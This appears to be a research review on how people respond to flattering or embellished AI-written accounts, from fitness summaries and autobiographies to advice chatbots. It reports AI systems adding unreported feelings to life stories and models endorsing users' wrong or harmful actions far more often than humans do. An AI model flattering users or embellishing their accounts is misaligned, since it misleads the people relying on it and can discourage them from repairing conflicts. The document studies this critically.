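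The use of the first person also affected reactions. Some participants found it natural and less judgemental than advice from a therapist. Others found it presumptuous, and one asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" The woman who missed her jagged parts said she could accept a new perspective more easily from an outside voice, such as "You've come this far". Strava's summaries are already written in an outside voice and still annoyed people, so changing the pronoun alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

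### A life story with added feelings

The autobiography tool *StorySage* writes drafts from interviews and lets users edit them between sessions. In its user study, the drafts added feelings but no false memories, and participants also reported how satisfied they were.

The study recruited 28 people from the freelancing site Upwork. Half of them first tried a simpler system, which relied on a fixed list of interview questions and did not let users edit the text. The other half used only StorySage. Everyone had two 15-minute interviews with their system, read the resulting autobiography and rated the experience on seven-point scales.

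StorySage users were more satisfied overall, with a median score one point higher (p = 0.01, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). They also rated their autobiographies one point higher for completeness. Accuracy ratings differed by half a point, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.327), and there was only weak evidence that users preferred StorySage's writing style (p = 0.095).

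StorySage's users were more satisfied, but other differences between the two systems explain this more simply than embellishment does. StorySage's autobiographies were nearly twice as long, at about 1,064 words against 557, and covered 33 memories on average against 14. Its users could also steer the interview and correct the draft. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, and in a few cases users of both noticed that the text overstated the emotional tone of their memories. The study shows that people can be pleased with an autobiography despite some exaggerated feelings, but not that the exaggeration pleased them.

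Only some of the users considered those feelings inaccurate. Marsh and Tversky found that people are similarly lenient about their own retellings. Other users objected to the voice. One woman, who had answered in short sentences, said that "the tone of writing didn't feel like me". A questionnaire with a single item on accuracy will therefore miss some of what bothers people about an embellished life story.

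Removing the emotion would not have solved the problem. A user of the simpler system complained that it left out feelings she had described in the interview. She wanted emotion in the story, as long as it was emotion she had reported.

Another woman was delighted, and said that StorySage had written "a better biography for me than I could do myself". Someone who would otherwise have no autobiography may accept a few adjectives that aren't their own, even though a confident writer would cut them.

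Thirteen people from the group that began with the simpler system later evaluated StorySage too. Eight preferred StorySage, three preferred the simpler system and two had no preference. Since they always used StorySage second, practice or fatigue may have influenced the result. One woman in this comparison said StorySage had presented her information less accurately.

### Illness stories meant for other people

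People with chronic illnesses often have to give accounts of their lives that explain symptoms others can't see, and the help they receive can depend on whether a doctor or employer believes them. *The Labor of Storytelling* (Goel, Mott and Ford, 2026) reports interviews with 21 adults in the United States about using AI to give these accounts. Participants' conditions included lupus, Crohn's disease and epilepsy.

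Each participant used a prototype to work through a real conversation that they had found hard to frame. A chatbot asked about the illness and listed short statements for the participant to check. The participant then chose an audience and a tone, and the system wrote three versions based on patterns that the sociologist Arthur Frank had identified in illness stories. The patterns were restitution (roughly, recovery), chaos (disorder) and quest (personal growth). A panel labelled "Didn't Fit" listed what each version had left out. The researchers wanted to learn which kinds of help people would accept or resist, so they did not ask for ratings.

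Some of the warmest reactions came before the system had written any story. One woman felt "really understood and heard" when she saw her account reduced to a list of statements, and she found the precision reassuring. Another said the list made her experience feel "more real". A third said the statements made her feel empowered and ready to speak up.

As with the word "often" in the reframing study, these readers could compare each statement with their own experience, and they felt recognised when it fitted. This is some evidence that people can feel supported without embellishment, but it isn't conclusive, because a condensed first-person statement can sound more assertive than the rambling answer behind it. The woman who felt empowered said that the system was feeding her account back to her with "power", so she may have partly liked the added force.

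One participant described welcoming an unflattering account from ChatGPT, which she used to correct her own rosy memory. She told it about her bad days. When a doctor asked how she had been, she would start to say that she was fine and then check the log, which might show that her blood pressure had been up for a week.

One man complained that AI-written drafts lost "the tone, or the nuance, or the humor" and that the result "doesn't sound like me". Another participant rewrote AI text to make it feel more like their own words, even though they didn't expect the recipient to detect the AI. But the woman who had felt heard regarded an AI-written account as "something that is created by me", since the system was only giving back what she had put in. That argument would no longer hold if the model had added a scene or a feeling.

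Accurate accounts could also be unacceptable. One man strongly criticised a draft for a workplace conversation because it mentioned his medication, information that would help a doctor but could cause trouble with an employer. He expected the model to anticipate this, or at least to learn from what he had told it before.

Goel and colleagues did not set out to study flattery, and their participants had volunteered for a long paid interview, which probably attracted people willing to give such tools a chance. But their interviews show, as the fitness and reframing studies don't, that a flattering account can put a patient at a disadvantage. Someone who sounds brave and thriving may find it harder to get treatment or time off work.

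### Who asked for the account, and who could change it?

The people in these studies stood in very different positions towards the text:

| Study | Who wanted the account | Who could change it | Who would read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalawadi and colleagues | Strava supplied it without a request | Nobody, though users could rate it or switch the feature off | The athlete |
| Yang and colleagues | Participants wrote the original and agreed to try the tool | Participants, but only after they had rated it | The writer |
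| *StorySage* | Participants gave interviews in order to produce it | Participants, between sessions | The user, and perhaps family or friends |
| Goel and colleagues | Participants brought a conversation they had to prepare for | Participants, at several stages | A doctor, employer, relative or friend |

The angriest reactions came from Strava users, who had not requested the summaries and could not correct them. Several objected that the company had switched the feature on without asking, a complaint unrelated to the accuracy of the praise. The Strava comments came from a public forum where people go to complain, while the other reactions came from study participants, who had reasons to be polite. That could also explain the difference in anger, so these reactions don't establish that people tolerate embellishment when they have some control over it.

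Yang and colleagues had participants rate the reframed texts before editing them, but not after, so it is unclear how much of the lost ownership the editing restored. A second rating would have tested the effect of control more directly.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study in which people wrote gratitude letters or reflections with different forms of AI support, gives a rough indication that the kind of help matters. In the co-writing group, where the AI suggested text, 10% of people raised concerns about authenticity and personal voice, compared with 5% in a group that received "scaffolding" for their own writing. One co-writer found the suggestions "fake and inauthentic" for something that ought to be sincere. However, one participant in the scaffolding group felt increasingly reliant on the AI as the exercise went on.

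Those percentages are much lower than the 67.9% of Yang and colleagues' participants who found the new text less true to their current selves, but the measures are not comparable. Yang and colleagues asked every participant to rate authenticity, while the gratitude figures count people who raised a concern about it. Many people may notice that a text isn't quite true to them and not mind enough to mention it.

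The risk to people from an inflated account depends on who reads it. A runner who reads an inflated summary alone may dismiss it, or may train too hard the next day. If a relative reads an inflated autobiography, the family may come to remember the false version. An employer or doctor may act immediately on an inflated account of an illness. None of the studies varied the reader while keeping the text the same, so these differences are a reasonable guess.

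### The nearest experiment

None of these studies gave participants both an accurate and an embellished account of the same personal experience, so they leave open which one people would prefer. A randomised experiment in *Perfectly to a Tee* (Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close, but its stories were about somebody else.

The researchers recruited 174 online workers and 172 students, all aged 18 to 25. Each participant chose a common negative thought, such as the feeling of having achieved less than others, and described their own situation. They then read a first-person story about someone with a similar struggle. Half read a story that other people had written from real experience and researchers had edited. The other half read a version that GPT-4 had rewritten to match their own description. The researchers told the model to present the new version as someone's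 experience, although nobody had lived through its events.

| Rating (1–7) | Group | Human-written story | Tailored AI story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatable | Online workers | 5.16 | 5.75 |
| Relatable | Students | 4.48 | 5.05 |
| Authentic | Online workers | 5.03 | 4.92 |
| Authentic | Students | 4.34 | 4.29 |

Both groups found the tailored stories more relatable. The researchers had expected the tailored stories to seem less authentic, but the differences were small and not statistically reliable. Among the online workers, the tailored stories also weakened belief in the negative thought by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.26 for the human-written ones. The students showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

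So readers can find an invented account no less authentic than one based on real events. This finding applies only in part to summaries of a reader's own life, for two reasons. Participants could not check a stranger's story against their own memories, as a runner can check a summary of their own run. They also rated authenticity by how the story portrayed characters, settings and emotions, so a good novel could have scored highly too.

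Some comments suggest that a story can resemble the reader's own experience too closely. A few participants recognised their own details in the story and found it improbable that someone else had been through exactly the same thing. Others thought the stories were too positive, whoever had written them, especially if their own problem was beyond their control. The man with the visa problem had made a similar complaint about his reframed text. But one reader of a tailored story said that a story like their own "with a happy ending" was important and gave guidance.

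Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the author and the degree of tailoring together, and both kinds of story aimed to be hopeful, so their experiment can't show how much readers liked the invention itself. Researchers could test this by randomly giving runners returning from injury, such as Dana, either a faithful summary or an embellished one in the same warm tone, then asking separately whether they enjoyed it, believed it and wanted another like it. The trial would need to last for weeks, because the Strava user who eventually found the praise meaningless would have rated it well at first.

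## Why can someone enjoy a flattering account and still doubt it?

Psychologists explain much of how people react to praise by two motives: self-enhancement, the wish to be seen favourably, and self-verification, the wish to be seen as one sees oneself. Praise satisfies both in people who think well of themselves, but for people who don't, it is pleasant to hear and yet contradicts what they believe. Yang and colleagues' participants faced a mild form of this conflict when they read the kinder versions of their own stories.

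The two motives lead to different predictions about someone who thinks they are bad with people and hears that they are charming. If self-enhancement dominates, they should welcome the compliment, perhaps more than a confident person would, because they need it more. If self-verification dominates, they should prefer a less flattering assessment, because people rely on their view of themselves to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to act, and even a kind contradiction of that view is unsettling.

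In 1975 the psychologist Shrauger suggested that both predictions were right, but about different reactions. How people felt about feedback would depend on how favourable it was, while how accurate they judged it to be would depend on whether it matched their existing view of themselves. He based this on separate studies that had each measured only one kind of reaction.

### Praise from behind a mirror

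Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, measured both reactions in the same people. They recruited 106 psychology students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a large group on a questionnaire about social confidence, and dropped five who became suspicious of the procedure. Each student read aloud from a book while an evaluator supposedly watched through a one-way mirror. The experimenter then brought in an evaluation that the researchers had prepared in advance. Some students read that they seemed socially self-confident and probably felt at ease around people they didn't know well, while others read the opposite.

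The students then rated the accuracy of the evaluation, filled in a mood checklist and answered questions about how much they liked the evaluator.

| Student's view of self | Evaluation | Accuracy (5–45) | Mood (0–89, higher is better) | Liking for evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Favourable | 32.5 | 67.1 | 12.9 |
| Positive | Unfavourable | 10.5 | 55.1 | 7.0 |
| Negative | Favourable | 20.6 | 59.9 | 12.9 |
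| Negative | Unfavourable | 29.2 | 52.0 | 10.1 |

Students with low social confidence were in a better mood and liked their evaluator more after praise than after criticism. But they thought the criticism was more accurate.

The "negative" group's doubt about the praise was fairly mild. Their score of 20.6 is a little below the middle of the accuracy scale, whereas the confident students dismissed criticism almost completely. The "negative" group also had only middling opinions of themselves, averaging 46 on the confidence questionnaire, two points below its midpoint. People with a poor view of themselves might have doubted the praise more.

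The unconfident students may also have had good reason to doubt the praise. Observers who watched the speeches rated the confident students as more sociable and self-assured, so the praise probably fitted the unconfident students less well. They could have rejected it because it didn't match what they knew about themselves, even if they had no particular wish to have their self-view confirmed.

The order of the questions affected students' reported mood but not their judgements of accuracy. When mood questions came first, students who had received praise scored about 15 points higher than those who had received criticism, but the gap was only 5 points when accuracy questions came first. Swann and colleagues could not tell whether the gap shrank because a few more minutes had passed or because students had been thinking about accuracy. No group received neutral feedback, so the smaller gap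 may reflect fading hurt from criticism as much as fading pleasure from praise. Still, an app that asks for a rating as soon as someone has read a summary is probably measuring their emotional reaction near its peak.

### What happened across many studies

In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, Kwang and Swann (2010) combined the results of studies that could compare two motives, self-enhancement and self-verification. They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 the largest possible. The self-enhancement figure measures how far people in general favoured positive feedback, and the self-verification figure measures how far that preference depended on their view of themselves. A self-verification effect can appear when people with low self-views favour praise less than others do, even if they still prefer it to criticism.

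| Reaction | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements about the feedback, such as its accuracy | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Seeking out feedback | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The top two rows support Shrauger's idea, but the 1987 experiment made the split look clearer than it is. The "judgements" row also covers matters such as whether people credit themselves for a success. For accuracy ratings alone, the two effects were about equal, at 0.31 for self-enhancement and 0.33 for self-verification. So people tend to believe praise more than criticism, apart from the effect of what they already think of themselves.

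Even that balance depends on which studies are included. Before Kwang and Swann removed those they considered unsuitable, the accuracy figures favoured self-enhancement, 0.27 to 0.20. They gave a reason for each exclusion, and several are convincing. In one excluded study, for example, nobody received negative feedback. But Swann developed self-verification theory, so the same analysis by someone with less at stake would be useful.

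A few of the studies asked people how satisfied they were with their feedback, which is close to what app makers ask their users. On this measure, self-enhancement reached 0.62 and self-verification only 0.03. People's satisfaction with a flattering account may therefore be almost no guide to whether they recognise themselves in it.

Self-enhancement was also stronger than self-verification (0.41 against 0.27) when people rated how much they wanted to read various pieces of feedback, but weaker (0.18 against 0.32) when they had to pick one. A survey asking whether users would enjoy more praise could therefore overestimate how many would choose it.

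The last two rows of the table concern couples. Kwang and Swann argue that people put up with an unflattering but familiar view of themselves only if it doesn't threaten the relationship. Someone who is dating may take criticism as a sign that their partner is about to leave. Someone in a secure marriage may find it reassuring that their spouse knows they are disorganised, and may worry that they can't live up to excessive admiration.

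A fitness app is unlikely to leave its user, so an honest account from it should be easier to accept. However, some isolated Strava users seemed to value the AI's comments as company, and they might take a less warm comment as a small rejection. The studies in the meta-analysis involved feedback from people or tests, so they can't show whether honest feedback is easier to accept from an app.

Kwang and Swann estimate that roughly 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive views of themselves. This affects how to interpret almost any experiment on flattery. If most participants believe the praise they receive, this could be because it flatters them or because it confirms what they already thought, and researchers can't tell which unless they measure self-views beforehand.

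### Descriptions that fit everybody

People can also believe praise because it is too vague to be wrong. The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept a general description as uniquely true of oneself. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, demonstrated it on his own psychology class, which had 39 students according to a Colby College psychology blog. The students took a personality test, and a week later each received what looked like an individual result. As Dickson and Kelly (1985) recount in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, everyone got the same text, mostly taken from a newsstand astrology book. On average, they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. Nobody gave it less than 2, and only five gave it less than 4.

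The students may have been right that the description fit them, since a statement that is true of everyone is true of each of them. Forer compared such statements to having two eyes, a trait all vertebrates share and that therefore can't distinguish one from another. Their mistake was to take the good fit as evidence that the test had revealed something about them.

A workout summary can work the same way. "You kept going when it got hard" fits nearly every finished run. Dana, the runner returning from a calf injury, would probably agree with it and might feel that the app understood her, although nothing in her watch data supports it.

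In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar reasoning among people who use chatbots for fortune-telling. They analysed 232 posts and more than 23,000 comments on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and interviewed 32 users and professional fortune-tellers. Most commenters who took a clear position thought the readings worked, and they often called them accurate because they fitted the person's life.

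Some careful users repeated a question or put it to another model. That would reveal inconsistent answers but not a Barnum statement, because two chatbots can easily produce the same sentence when it applies to everybody.

### Invented predictions about investors

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, an MIT master's thesis by Eunhae Lee (2024), tested whether people find vague AI statements more believable when the statements are favourable. Lee recruited 300 adults online and analysed the answers of the 238 who finished and passed her attention checks. Participants gave their birth details for a horoscope, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. They then read three predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly based on one source each: astrology, their personality and an AI analysis of how they had played.

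All the predictions were prewritten. Half of the participants read that they made rational decisions and would earn above-average returns, while the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Participants rated every prediction from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The table shows average ratings across all three sources, and the last column divides each gap by the typical spread of the ratings.

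| Quality | Favourable (119 people) | Unfavourable (119 people) | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 0.90 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.42 |

Measured in standard deviations, the gaps for validity and personalisation are fairly large by the usual conventions, and the other two are moderate. Eunhae Lee reports them as increases of 36%, 42%, 27% and 22%. The standard deviations are a better guide to size, because the percentages come from a statistical model's estimates for one reference group (women with a bachelor's degree judging the AI prediction) and would change if the scale started at 0 instead of 1.

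Participants believed the unfavourable predictions less than the favourable ones, even though both were equally vague, so vagueness alone doesn't produce belief. People trusted astrology less overall, but favourable predictions had about the same advantage whether they supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality test, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

This could be consistent with the 1987 experiment, even though some people in that experiment doubted the praise they received. Eunhae Lee's list of measures does not include how participants saw themselves as investors beforehand. If most considered themselves sensible with money, the favourable prediction confirmed their view and the unfavourable one challenged it, so both motives would produce the same result. A minority who thought of themselves as reckless could have rejected the praise without noticeably changing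 the averages. The study also had no neutral prediction, so the gap may come partly from people resisting criticism.

People who received favourable predictions rated them 5.18 for personalisation but only 4.07 for reliability, almost exactly the middle of the scale. No direct replication seems to have appeared since, and the participants judged a forecast of their behaviour rather than an account of something they had done.

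### Flattery from a machine

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports what appears to be the first experiment on flattery by computers. Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer and received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the computer's compliments were unrelated to their performance. Even so, they reported better moods than the generic feedback group and rated their own performance, the computer and the interaction more highly. Their responses were similar to those of the sincere praise group.

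It seems people can enjoy praise even when they know it is empty. The higher reports of performance suggest that some of the praise may also have affected what people believed. The experiment had only about 14 people per group, too few to show that flattery and sincere praise have the same effect.

Later experiments found that flattery can make people like a computer more but trust it less. In Eun-Ju Lee's *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Flattery improved only women's impressions of the computer, and only when it appeared as text with a cartoon character. Flattery also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. In a second experiment in Lee's *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (2010), people again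 found a flattering computer more socially attractive but doubted its claims more.

These participants discounted the compliments and also became less willing to accept the computer's trivia answers, which had nothing to do with the praise. If summaries work the same way, adding "What a superb comeback!" to an accurate account of Dana's run could make her trust the correct numbers less.

*When Flattery Backfires* reports a similar mixture in a more recent experiment, in which 167 people interacted with an AI agent that recommended a brand's products. Flattery made the agent seem both warmer and less authentic, and each impression affected what people thought of the brand and whether they intended to buy.

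Findings about social reactions to machines don't always hold up. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) studied one such reaction in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, and a 2020 study looked for a comparable effect with robots but did not find it. The evidence that flattering computers win people over is also mixed, since the effect held for only some participants in Eun-Ju Lee's 2008 study.

### When does belief follow enjoyment?

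The 1987 experiment suggests that a reader can like a flattering summary without believing it, while the Barnum effect suggests that the reader will both like and believe it. None of these experiments used summaries of the reader's own activities, so applying their results to a case like Dana's involves some guesswork.

One difference is how definite the claim is. Forer's students could interpret an ambiguous description however suited them. The note in the 1987 experiment wasn't very specific either, but it made a clear claim about a trait the students already had an opinion on. Dana might happily accept "You know when to push and when to hold back" but reject "You are back to your best," because she used to run the same distance ten minutes faster.

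People with a settled self-view should be more likely to doubt a flattering account, since self-verification theory concerns firmly held beliefs. Unlike someone on their first run, Dana can compare the praise with years of runs. This fits the impression that novices were more receptive to Strava's encouragement than experienced athletes were. But when Swann and colleagues measured how certain students were of their self-views, they found that certainty made no difference, though they had recruited only people with unusually high or low scores.

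Confident people can find praise excessive too. Kwang and Swann cite a study in which people with positive self-views felt less close to spouses who had an extremely high opinion of them. A good runner may be pleased to read that she ran well but put off by a comparison with an Olympic champion.

Belief also depends on what the reader can check. Eunhae Lee's participants could not look up their future returns. Dana, however, remembers whether she walked, so she would probably reject a claim that she ran without a break, no matter how much she enjoyed reading it.

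Checking whether praise is accurate also takes effort. Swann and colleagues proposed that people register almost at once whether feedback is favourable, but need longer to compare it with what they know about themselves. Eun-Ju Lee's 2010 results fit this idea, because participants' extra suspicion of the flattering computer disappeared when they had to do another task at the same time. Someone who glances at a workout summary while answering a message may enjoy the praise without stopping to doubt it.

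## Do people choose flattering AI over critical AI?

People who enjoy praise from an AI might still go to a blunter one for advice. Three research teams have tested this with chatbots that discuss users' personal problems. In all three projects, participants on average liked an agreeable chatbot more than a critical one. Two teams had each participant rate only one chatbot, while the third let participants try three and pick one, which tests choice more directly.

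### How often chatbots take the user's side

In their study of advice on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues first measured how agreeable existing chatbots were. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2025. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third experiment and slightly changes some of the figures.

The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work. Another model then judged whether each response explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

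| Prompts | Humans who endorsed the action | AI responses that endorsed it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful actions | No human comparison | 47% |

One Reddit poster had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. The community thought visitors should take their litter home, but AI responses included the claim that it was "perfectly reasonable" to leave it on the branches of a tree, according to the radio station WYSU (2026).

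The study's best-known result, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. According to Stanford University (2026), the figure combines the advice requests, where the gap was 48 points, and the Reddit posts, where it was 51. It can't be a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view, which reads like a relative increase. A 49% relative increase would raise the human rate on general advice from 39% to only 58%. The models' rate was more than twice the human rate, and The Decoder reports that individual models were between 38 and 55 points above the human rate.

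The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. Cheng and colleagues chose posts that the community had condemned, so every disagreement with the community counted as siding with the user. A model that chose sides at random would have endorsed about half of the posters. Random answers can't explain the 87% on general advice, though, and Christian and Mazor found favouritism more directly by switching the user from one side of a dispute to the other.

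The percentages also leave out responses that took no explicit position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice responses took a clear side, so the 87% describes less than a third of its responses. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they also counted implicit approval. Their human answers came from professional advice columnists and the most popular Reddit replies, and may be more critical than the answers most people would get from friends.

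### Advice after a quarrel

The experiments involved 2,405 adults in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person asking for a verdict on one of four quarrels. Reddit users had sided against that person and GPT-4o had taken the person's side, but participants didn't know about either verdict. They read a reply that either endorsed their imagined behaviour or agreed with Reddit, then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

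In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item, on scales from 1 to 7, when the reply took their side.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
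|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

"Repair" covered apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Willingness to do these things fell by about 10% in the live chats and by 21% to 28% in the imagined quarrels. In messages to the other person, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose side the AI had taken.

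The chatbot's replies changed people's view of the quarrel more than their view of the chatbot. In the live chats, agreement made participants about one point more confident that they were right, but raised their rating of the response by less than half a point. Participants did not find the critical chatbot useless.

Most of the self-reports were about what people intended to do, and they came right after a single conversation. Someone who felt vindicated then might still apologise a week later.

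Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even though these models took the user's side. These were free comments, so they don't establish that sycophantic and non-sycophantic models seemed equally objective on average. In the second experiment, the AI's agreement had a stronger effect on people who rated the AI as more objective. However, the researchers did not vary objectivity, so some people may have rated the AI as objective because it had already convinced them.

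Knowing that the advice came from AI did not detectably reduce its influence either. When participants believed that a person had written a reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the writer's morality 1.09 points more than when they believed the same words came from AI. But this belief made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

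Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone had no reliable effect of its own, even on users' willingness to use the AI again, after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Users had more moral trust in the AI when it took their side, but a friendly tone made this gain smaller, perhaps because warmth and agreement together look like an attempt to please.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but didn't include a neutral group, because they had found that people often took supposedly neutral replies for approval. The differences in the table could therefore arise because people enjoyed being agreed with, were irritated by criticism, or both. Comparing two extremes also can't show how much agreement people want. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as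 replies became more validating.

The live chats were also ambiguous because nobody had judged who was at fault in the conflicts participants discussed. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for conflicts in which right and wrong were unclear, partly so that people could change their minds. Some participants had presumably behaved well. For them, the critical chatbot was less accurate, and they may have been right to rate the flattering one higher.

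### Three chatbots, one choice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In the fifth, participants chose among chatbots, including a neutral one.

All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to agree with the user's views and support them. The neutral chatbot wrote an ordinary reply, and a second step then removed any validating language. The researchers added this step because they considered language models sycophantic by default. The challenging chatbot had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden earlier exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

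Five hundred people each described a situation on which they wanted advice. They exchanged three messages with each of three chatbots, presented in random order as Models A, B and C, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 273 people (54.6%), and the reported test statistic implies that the other two were chosen by 125 and 102. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations had a detectable effect on the choice.

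This share is well above the one-third that each chatbot would receive by chance, but it is only a small majority, and nearly half of these participants preferred a chatbot that did not simply take their side. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the wider population of such users could be from about 50% to 59%.

People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who picked the challenging chatbot to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

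The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they named useful advice as a reason, so usefulness can't explain why some people chose agreement and others didn't. An earlier study in the project supports this reading. In that study, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and then rated it, and the two chatbots scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

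The wording of the question may also have favored the sycophantic chatbot. Someone may want to keep chatting with a sympathetic listener but consult a more critical one before signing a lease. People also notice at once whether a conversation is easy, but three exchanges leave little time to find out whether advice is useful.

People can feel understood without being agreed with. In the interviews by Goel and colleagues, people with chronic illnesses felt heard when they read a precise list of what they had said. A chatbot could likewise describe a user's position accurately, acknowledge that it hurts, and still say that the other person had a point. The second step in making the neutral chatbot removed affirming language, and may have removed some of this acknowledgement too. Ibrahim and colleagues offered no chatbot that was as understanding as the sycophantic one but less inclined to agree,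 so the votes can't separate a preference for understanding from a preference for agreement.

### What happens after the conversation

The first four studies examined whether an agreeable chatbot affects how people see their friends, partners and families. In the first, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both.

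People nevertheless received the more personal kinds of support from AI. In the second study, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and recognition (by 0.73). In a third study, of 592 people, participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (by 0.18 standard deviations). They were also slightly more inclined to feel that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26).

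The fourth study lasted three weeks and started with 1,400 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots. The conversations were about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement might do some harm. A comparison group used no chatbot.

The appeal of agreement did not wear off. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory between conversations, while their other ratings stayed flat or slipped slightly. Some Strava users, by contrast, grew tired of praise that never varied. The chatbot's agreement may have sounded less repetitive because participants discussed a new problem each time, or three weeks may have been too short for them to tire of it.

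By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. There was no clear sign that the flattery inflated their opinion of themselves, since their intellectual humility did not change and they did not rate themselves any higher above the average person.

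Comparisons with the neutral chatbot suggest that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found in the quarrel experiments came from the critical AI making people less sure of themselves. Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but no more certain than the neutral group. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. The evidence is indirect, because the two teams asked different questions, and blaming someone else more is different from feeling more in the right.

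### The ordinary chatbot as a third option

Most people use a chatbot without changing its settings, so it matters whether the default model behaves more like the agreeable or the critical version. Hall and Hart (2026) tested this in a paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The paper's title is a question about whether AI loosens people's thinking or people's taste for validation shapes AI. Jason Lee's Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), written with AI assistance, describes the experiment.

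In one study, 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in greater depth and felt they had learned more.

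Users would rate the validating chatbot higher if asked about enjoyment and the challenging one higher if asked about learning. Neither rating would show who made the better decision about their relationship, which Hall and Hart did not measure. Users' longer replies don't necessarily reflect better thinking, since people have more to explain when their view is challenged. People may also assume they learned something from a conversation because it was demanding.

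People found the default model about as appealing and enjoyable as the validating one, and put about as much thought into their replies. Jason Lee doesn't report the sizes of these differences, and with roughly 150 people per group, the study could have missed a modest one. But the finding is consistent with the other projects. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot was about as agreeable as commercial products, and people were also more satisfied with Naveed and Fain's default assistant than with a rigorous one.

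If the default model is already agreeable, its popularity is weak evidence that users would choose agreement over an alternative, because most of them never try one. Hall and Hart lean towards the view that AI is agreeable because people want validation. Their experiment shows that people do want it, which gives developers a reason to provide it, but it doesn't show how the default model became agreeable.

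### Choosing agreement when there is no right answer

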